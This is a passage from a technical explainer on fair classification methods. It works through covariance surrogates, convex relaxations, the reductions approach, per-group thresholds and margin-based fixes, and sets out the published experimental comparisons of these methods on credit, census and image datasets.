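A repayer with a score of 2 has a logistic loss of 0.13. To count as only half a yes, this person has to be split evenly between scores of 4 and 0, which raises the loss to 0.36. Under the weaker relaxation, counting as half a yes did not raise the loss.

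However, the loss rises only to 0.69 as z approaches zero, so the program can count this person as a refusal with an extra loss of about 0.57, even though the score is still 2. It will do so whenever this reduces the fairness penalty by more than the extra loss. This is why the relaxation tends to underestimate disparity, and why the underestimate gets worse as the fairness penalty grows.

Deza and colleagues measured this on artificial data with 15 to 100 people and ten features. The task was to predict a number, and the penalty covered disparity at 41 thresholds. The optimality gap is the most that a solution's objective could exceed the best possible value, as a share of that solution's objective.

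| Weight on fairness | Convex relaxation | With coordinate descent | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 32.1% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| 0.50 | 56.2% | 36.5% | 12.7% |

The relaxation took about a quarter of a second on these small problems and about five seconds with 2,000 people. The mixed-integer solver had up to an hour per problem, and Deza and colleagues consider it impractical for more than 100 people. It left an average gap of 5% with the new formulation, compared with 37% with the one based on M.

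As a compromise, coordinate descent starts from the relaxed solution and changes one coefficient at a time, using the real disparity. The disparity changes only when someone's score crosses a threshold, so the best value of a coefficient is either the one that minimises the loss alone or one that puts somebody exactly on a threshold. The program can check all of these values. This took about two seconds on the small problems and roughly halved the average gap. The method can still get stuck where no change to a single coefficient helps, even if changing two together would.

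Following the real disparity closely can lead to fragile decisions, so Deza and colleagues also penalise disparity at several evenly spaced thresholds on either side of zero. Placing people just above or just below the boundary then does little to reduce the penalty.

### When minimising the surrogate gives the optimal decisions

For all its faults, the covariance penalty is exactly right in one sense. Song and colleagues compare two objectives with the same fixed λ:

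real: half the error + λ × covariance of group and decision

surrogate: average logistic loss + λ × covariance of group and score

Here "group" is 1 for members of the favoured group and 0 for everyone else, so both objectives penalise the favoured group's advantage. The question is whether the classifiers that minimise the surrogate and real objectives make the same decisions.

Their condition extends the one by Scott, which applied to accuracy alone. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ again be the losses for positive and negative labels, and let k₁ and k₀ be the fairness surrogates for members of the favoured group and for everyone else. Let p be the favoured group's share of the population. For demographic parity and an attribute-blind classifier, the decisions match when

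1. ℓ₁′(0) < ℓ₀′(0)
2. k₁′(0) − k₀′(0) = ℓ₀′(0) − ℓ₁′(0)
3. ½ℓ₁′(0) + ½ℓ₀′(0) + λ × (p × k₁′(0) + (1 − p) × k₀′(0)) = 0

The theorem also requires the combined objective to be strictly convex in each person's score and to have a finite lowest value. Under mild additional assumptions, the three conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

Logistic loss has slopes of −½ and +½ at zero. The covariance penalty is (1 − p) × f for the favoured group and −p × f for everyone else, so its slopes are 1 − p and −p. The first condition holds because −½ is less than ½. The second holds because both sides equal 1. The third holds because the two logistic slopes sum to zero, as do p × (1 − p) and −(1 − p) × p.

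The second condition, the new one, requires the surrogates for accuracy and fairness to trade off at the same rate near the boundary as the real quantities do. Doubling the covariance term would violate this condition but do limited harm, because the solution would then be optimal for a penalty of 2λ instead of λ.

One can also see the match directly. For people with given features, let q be the probability of a positive label and g the probability of belonging to the favoured group. Setting the slope of the surrogate objective to zero gives

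σ(f) = q − λ × (g − p)

The score is positive when the right-hand side is above one-half, which is exactly when approval lowers the real objective. Song and colleagues also cover training that stops before reaching the minimum. If the surrogate objective is within 0.02 of its minimum, the real objective is within √(0.02 / 2) = 0.1 of its minimum.

The equation also limits λ. A sigmoid always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side must too, for practically everyone. The penalty therefore has to be smaller than both of these:

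the lowest value of q / (g − p) among people with g > p

the lowest value of (1 − q) / (p − g) among people with g < p

Beyond this limit, the objective has no minimum because it keeps decreasing as some scores go to infinity. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to a score is at most 1 in magnitude, while the slope of the linear penalty grows with λ and stays the same however extreme the score becomes. The limit depends on the people for whom q is closest to 0 or 1, and it can be zero. In one simulation, Song and colleagues had to restrict two normally distributed features to values between −6 and 6, which gave a limit of 1.18. Without the restriction, no positive λ would have been admissible.

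They found a similar breakdown on 150,000 consumer credit records. A support vector machine predicted serious delinquency, and the constraint was equality of opportunity between borrowers under 25 and everyone else. Without a penalty, the two groups' detection rates differed by 12.7 percentage points. The difference fell to 0.15 points at λ = 0.9, with no loss of accuracy by their cost-weighted measure, but rose to 48.9 points at λ = 2. The near-perfect result at 0.9 is partly luck, because only about 217 of the delinquent borrowers were under 25, and reclassifying one of them changes that group's detection rate by almost half a point.

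Even when λ is within the admissible range, zero covariance doesn't guarantee zero disparity. The theorem matches the two objectives at the same λ, but the λ that removes the covariance usually differs from the one that removes the disparity.

The earlier example of a lender with 1,000 applicants shows how far apart they can be. Group 0 makes up 60% of the applicants, and the classifier may use the protected attribute. Without a penalty, the selection rates are 60% and 40%. Minimising the surrogate objective with λ = 0.068 makes the average score about 0.40 in both groups, so the covariance is zero:

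| Chance of repaying | Score without penalty | Score in group 0, λ = 0.068 | Score in group 1, λ = 0.068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.48 | 4.69 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.52 | −0.24 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.55 | −1.81 |

No score has changed sign, so the disparity is still 20 points. Much of the change in group 1's average comes from applicants with a 95% chance of repaying, whom the lender would have approved anyway. The theorem holds here because these decisions also minimise the real objective at λ = 0.068, a penalty too small to make changing any of them worthwhile.

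Parity requires a λ between 0.125 and 0.167. But the admissible range ends at 0.083, where the scores of group 1's safest applicants become infinite, so no admissible λ achieves parity. Adding a penalty on large weights, as SearchFair does, would keep the scores finite, but the theorem would no longer guarantee optimal decisions.

Like Scott's result, the theorem assumes that the score can be any function of the features, so even the match at a fixed λ can fail with a linear model.

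## Accuracy and disparity in measured comparisons

Researchers have tested both the reductions approach and covariance constraints on real data, but mostly in separate experiments with different features and baselines. In the largest comparison, a simpler method that sets a separate threshold for each group matched or beat the reductions approach. Unlike the reductions approach and covariance constraints, however, this method needs the protected attribute for every decision.

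### Tests of the reductions approach

Agarwal and colleagues tested exponentiated gradient on four datasets. They trained on a random 75% of each and measured error and disparity on the rest.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Earns more than $50,000 | Sex, or sex combined with race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffends | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passes the bar exam | Race |
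| Dutch census | 60,420 | Has a prestigious occupation | Sex |

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" used logistic regression and boosted trees, and varied the slack from 0.001 to 0.1 to get classifiers with different balances of error and disparity. It compared these with an unconstrained classifier and three older methods. Post-processing, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, trains an ordinary classifier and then adjusts its scores separately for each group to remove the disparity. The other two methods, relabelling and reweighting, are both by Kamiran and Calders and aim only at demographic parity.

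Reweighting weights each combination of group and label so that the label is independent of the group. In the first lending example, group 0 has 60 repayers and 40 defaulters, and group 1 has 40 repayers and 60 defaulters. The combinations with 60 people get a weight of 5/6 and those with 40 get a weight of 5/4, so each combination counts as 50 people.

Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little effect on accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where error rose most. The reductions approach generally matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often produced classifiers that another method beat on both error and disparity. Reweighting was efficient but often left a substantial disparity, probably because it fixes the weights before training and never checks them against the classifier's decisions. Post-processing reduced disparity to a level statistically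 indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with higher error than the reductions approach at a similar disparity.

The experiments' design limits the conclusions in two ways. The baselines did not include covariance constraints. Also, post-processing needs the protected attribute at decision time, so Agarwal and colleagues gave it to every method as a feature. This made the comparison fair, but it left attribute-blind classifiers untested, although the paper lists the ability to produce them as one of the main advantages of its approach.

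### Covariance constraints on six datasets

Lohaus and colleagues removed the protected attribute from the features. They compared the covariance constraint with SearchFair, which adjusts a penalty until the real disparity is near zero, and with the proxy-Lagrangian game, which sets its multipliers from real counts. Each table cell gives the disparity in selection rates, in percentage points, followed by the error, both averaged over ten runs on test data. The flexible models use an RBF kernel. The last column gives the error of a classifier that makes the same decision about everyone.

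| Data and model | No constraint | Covariance | SearchFair | Proxy game | Same for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 25, 16% | 21, 16% | 2, 19% | 5, 18% | 48% |
| CelebA, flexible | 20, 15% | 17, 15% | 1, 17% | 1, 18% | 48% |
| Adult, linear | 25, 19% | 0, 24% | 0, 24% | 0, 24% | 24% |
| Adult, flexible | 21, 18% | 20, 18% | 1, 24% | 2, 24% | 24% |
| Dutch, linear | 17, 19% | 3, 23% | 2, 23% | 4, 25% | 48% |
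| Dutch, flexible | 16, 19% | 13, 20% | 2, 23% | 1, 25% | 48% |
| COMPAS, linear | 20, 34% | 3, 42% | 3, 45% | 6, 46% | 46% |
| COMPAS, flexible | 20, 32% | 12, 35% | 7, 40% | 4, 40% | 46% |
| Communities, linear | 65, 16% | 15, 27% | 1, 33% | 2, 32% | 34% |
| Communities, flexible | 67, 14% | 45, 20% | 2, 32% | 3, 32% | 34% |
| German credit, linear | 5, 25% | 7, 25% | 4, 26% | 3, 27% | 29% |
| German credit, flexible | 5, 25% | 6, 25% | 5, 25% | 6, 25% | 29% |

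With flexible models, the covariance constraint left a disparity of at least 12 points on every dataset except German credit. It worked much better with linear models. On Adult and the Dutch census, it gave about the same result as SearchFair, and on COMPAS it reached the same disparity as SearchFair with three points less error. However, it removed only 4 of 25 points of disparity on CelebA and was only partly successful on the communities data.

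Tuning the models' other settings for fairness instead of accuracy fixed most of the failures with flexible models, but not the failure with linear models on CelebA. That failure can't come from a flexible model giving a few people extreme scores, so it supports the view that equal average scores are a poor target on some data.

SearchFair's low disparities are less impressive when compared with the last column, which shows the error of a classifier that gives everyone the same decision. On Adult and the communities data, and with linear models on COMPAS, SearchFair's error was within two points of that baseline. SearchFair achieved parity with a small loss of accuracy only on CelebA and the Dutch census, where it added between two and four points of error and remained far more accurate than the baseline.

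The Adult result may be partly due to how Lohaus and colleagues prepared the data. They dropped sex and four other features, including capital gains and losses. Their unconstrained models had errors of 18% and 19%, compared with about 15% for the logistic regression of Zafar and colleagues. A constant classifier has an error of 24%, so their models could lose only 5 or 6 points of accuracy before doing no better than that.

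Enforcing equality of opportunity on Adult reduced accuracy less, at least for flexible models. SearchFair reduced the gap in selection rates among high earners from 24 points to 5 and raised error from 18% to 20%, while the covariance constraint left a gap of 15 points. With linear models, SearchFair again produced a constant classifier, but the covariance constraint reduced the gap from 18 points to 9 and raised error by one point. Some users would prefer that compromise to a useless classifier with no gap.

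The German credit results are too noisy to distinguish the methods, because the test set had only 300 people. Suppose 200 of them were men and 100 were women, and a perfectly fair lender approved 70% of applicants. The measured disparity would still have a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points, as large as most of the differences from zero in the table.

### Why the results don't add up to a ranking

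Both sets of experiments use the Adult, COMPAS and Dutch census datasets, but they prepare the data differently. Agarwal and colleagues included the protected attribute as a feature, while Lohaus and colleagues removed it. On COMPAS, Agarwal and colleagues used records of black and white defendants and included the COMPAS risk scores among the features, while Lohaus and colleagues compared white defendants with everyone else using five features. Any of these choices could change the results by more than the difference between the methods, so the figures may not be directly comparable.

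Other evaluations are usually informative about only one method at a time. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), an experimental evaluation of fair classifiers, includes covariance constraints for both demographic parity and equalized odds. Deza and colleagues tested both families against their own convex relaxation, but on different tasks. They compared it with covariance constraints for binary classification on CelebA, and with the regression version of the reductions approach for predicting grades, crime rates and the probability of a high income.

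In the regression tests, the relaxation was competitive with the reductions approach on new data and usually much faster. On 1,994 US communities, it took an average of 5 seconds per model, compared with 191 seconds for the reductions approach. On 20,649 law students, it took 56 seconds, compared with about 24 minutes. For logistic regression on 2,000 people from Adult, it was only about twice as fast.

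Deza and colleagues also found that the randomised predictors mixed accurate but less fair models, which had high probabilities, with fair but inaccurate ones, which had low probabilities. A randomised predictor can therefore do well on both measures on average but occasionally draw a poor model, to the detriment of the person being classified.

Defrance and colleagues complain that researchers keep comparing new methods with a small set of established ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. They also argue that the field can't have a general leaderboard, because the right definition of fairness depends on the application. Researchers can still rank methods for one definition on specified data.

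### Unprocessing

The most thorough comparison of this kind is *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), which examines the simplest method of achieving equalized odds. The method is to train an ordinary classifier to estimate each person's probability of a positive label, then choose a separate threshold for each group. Many researchers assumed that this was inferior to methods that build fairness into training. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models to test that assumption.

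"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" identifies two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually required post-processing to equalize error rates across groups exactly, while allowing other methods some disparity. They also compared methods that started from different underlying models, so an apparent advantage in fairness might only reflect a more accurate model.

Suppose that model A is 82% accurate with a disparity of 0.30, and model B, trained under a fairness constraint, is 80% accurate with a disparity of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures, but unprocessing makes them comparable. It keeps B's scores and resets each group's threshold to the value that gives the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness. If B's accuracy rises only to 81%, A has the better scores, and one would expect A to be more accurate than B once A's thresholds are set for a disparity of 0.05.

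The example of the lender with 1,000 applicants shows why this works. The classifier that satisfied demographic parity used thresholds of about 56% for group 0 and 41% for group 1. It used the same estimated probabilities as the unconstrained classifier, so moving both thresholds back to 50% recovers the original selection rates and error of 22.6%.

To allow slack in equalized odds, Cruz and Hardt calculate the true and false positive rates that each threshold would produce in each group. Plotting one rate against the other gives each group's ROC curve. Exact equalized odds requires every group to have the same pair of rates, so the classifier must usually make some decisions at random for a group whose curve allows better rates. With a slack of r, the rates can differ between groups by up to r, and a linear program finds the most accurate combination. In one of their examples, a slack of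 0.05 removed the need for randomness.

Their main data came from the 2018 American Community Survey. The five prediction tasks, including income, employment and health insurance, each covered 0.6 to 2.3 million people. The protected attribute was race, with four groups. They combined four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods, among them exponentiated gradient and grid search, and trained each of the 20 combinations with 50 different settings. From the 1,000 models for each task, they chose the most accurate after unprocessing, then adjusted its thresholds for different amounts of slack.

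On every task, this single model matched or beat all the others on test data, within 95% confidence intervals. The same was true with only the two largest racial groups, and on a smaller medical survey of 49,075 people. Exponentiated gradient was one of the two best methods that act during training, but it and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long as training the underlying boosted trees. The linear program for the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

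On three of the five survey tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. For one of these tasks, predicting who would move house, the method was grid search. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may sometimes gain accuracy from the extra computation they use. Their result therefore concerns how to reach a chosen level of fairness once one has good scores, and a fairness method may still help to produce those scores.

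The finding also agrees with theory. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if an unconstrained predictor is close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds is close to optimal for equalized odds, and Zeng and colleagues derived similar thresholds for demographic parity. Woodworth and colleagues constructed exceptions in 2017, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. They tested only tables of census and survey records, where boosted trees probably come close to the best possible predictions, and results could be different for images and text.

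This helps explain why post-processing did worse in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues. They adjusted given classifiers to remove all disparity, whereas Cruz and Hardt searched 1,000 models for the best scores and allowed some disparity to remain. A bank that has to use logistic regression can't make the same search. In the survey data, no model based on logistic regression came near the best balance of accuracy and fairness, so Cruz and Hardt's experiment gives little guidance on how such a bank should choose between thresholds and reductions. They also didn't test covariance constraints.

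### Two benchmarks from 2026

Newer results for exponentiated gradient are mixed. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic records, which a program generates from real ones, adding noise to protect privacy. Exponentiated gradient was the only training-time method that consistently improved fairness, and it preserved accuracy well. Grid search made almost no difference. However, methods that changed the data before training or the decisions after it reduced disparity more than exponentiated gradient did.

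*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared exponentiated gradient with FairTFM, which adapts a model pretrained for tabular data, on predicting income in Alabama. With age as the protected attribute, classical models trained by exponentiated gradient balanced accuracy and fairness better than FairTFM for equalized odds and equality of opportunity. FairTFM was competitive for demographic parity.

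The order of the methods changed when the researchers compared AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a random person with a positive label scores higher than a random person with a negative one. Exponentiated gradient's AUC dropped sharply, and FairTFM did best for all three protected attributes. A mixture of classifiers is badly suited to ranking people because its only score is the probability of approval. With two classifiers, this probability can take at most four values, so many applicants are tied. An institution that wants a risk score as well as a decision should not expect a good one from the mixture.

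### The cost of ignoring group membership

A lender can't apply group-specific thresholds without using the protected attribute when deciding on a loan. The lender may not have this attribute, and using it may count as disparate treatment. Deza and colleagues note that the law often requires decisions in sensitive areas to be made without it. The reductions approach and covariance constraints can both meet this requirement, but accuracy may fall substantially.

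The lender with 1,000 applicants gives an extreme case. Suppose that the lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying but nothing that reveals their group. Without a fairness constraint this changes nothing, since the lender approves everyone above 50% either way. Under exact demographic parity, the most accurate policies have these approval rates:

| Chance of repaying | Using group: group 0 | Using group: group 1 | Not using group |
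|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 55% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Error of policy | 23.8% | 23.8% | 41.8% |

Parity adds 1.2 points of error if the lender can use group membership and 19.2 points if it can't. The attribute-blind policy also refuses half of the safest applicants while approving everyone with a 40% chance. The safest applicants make up 40% of group 0 but only 20% of group 1, so approving them widens the gap. If the lender must never treat a safer applicant worse than a riskier one, the best way to reach parity is to approve everyone, with an error of 46.6%.

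Most real features reveal something about group membership. If a postcode identified the group exactly, an attribute-blind classifier could use it as a substitute for group membership, apply the group-specific thresholds, and bring the error back to 23.8%.

In 2018, Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova argued that attribute-blind methods generally give a worse balance of accuracy and parity than group-specific thresholds, and can treat members of the same group differently because of irrelevant features. In their hiring example, a constrained classifier learns to favour long hair because women have it more often. This helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women, although hair length is irrelevant to the job. They concluded that using the protected attribute openly is better.

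Their argument is strong on accuracy and transparency, but it doesn't remove the legal obstacle. The success of group-specific thresholds in Cruz and Hardt's tests also doesn't show which attribute-blind method is best, because those thresholds use group membership to make predictions, which the other methods are often meant to avoid.

### Disparity on new data

A classifier that satisfies its constraint on the training data may not satisfy it on new data. For example, on the communities data, SearchFair's flexible model had an average test gap of 30 points in equality of opportunity, about the same as with the covariance constraint, even though SearchFair adjusts its penalty to remove the gap in training. The training set had only 1,500 communities and the test set 494, and equality of opportunity uses only those with positive labels.

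Large neural networks can have the same problem even with much more data. In the networks that Deng and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs, the violation of equalized odds increased more than ten times as much as the error did from training to test data. The violation grew even when the constraint was loose. With grid search and tolerances of 0.05 and 0.10, it was 9% and 11% on the training images but 18% and 26% on the test images.

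Their remedy, FIFA, keeps small subgroups further from the decision boundary. The distance from the boundary to the nearest training example of a given label is called the margin, γ. If n examples have that label, the bound on mistakes in new data contains a term proportional to

1 / (γ√n)

Moving the boundary away from one label brings it closer to the other. The sum of the two terms is smallest when each margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4), so a label with 1,000 examples should have twice the margin of one with 16,000. To take account of fairness, FIFA replaces n with an adjusted size ñ, where

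1/√ñ = 1/√n + α × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in each group with that label, and α is the weight given to fairness. A small group makes ñ smaller and the margin larger. FIFA can also add a margin for the smaller group alone.

These are the violations of equalized odds on the test photographs:

| Tolerance | Ordinary loss | Margins based on label only | FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
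| 0.01 | 20.3% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 17.9% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 26.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Most of the improvement came from margins that depend only on the label. The group-specific part helped further, but only slightly at the loosest tolerance. Deng and colleagues limited α to at most 0.01. If 10,000 people share a label and 400 of them belong to the smaller group, an α of 0.01 lowers the adjusted size only from 10,000 to about 8,900. The extra margin for the smaller group therefore probably helped more than the adjusted size did.

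FIFA made almost no difference for logistic regression on the Dutch census. At a tolerance of 0.01, the violation with the ordinary loss was about 3.8% on training data and 4.4% on test data, and FIFA's figures were nearly identical. The model was simple and trained on tens of thousands of people, and its violation rose little from training to test data even without FIFA.

Deza and colleagues later got a similar benefit by penalising disparity at several thresholds around zero. They tested this on 1,000 CelebA examples, using half for training. An exact solver that considered only the real threshold did best on the training data. On the test data, their convex relaxation with 15 thresholds did about as well as the exact solver, and it reached lower disparities than the covariance constraint or the hinge-based approximation could.
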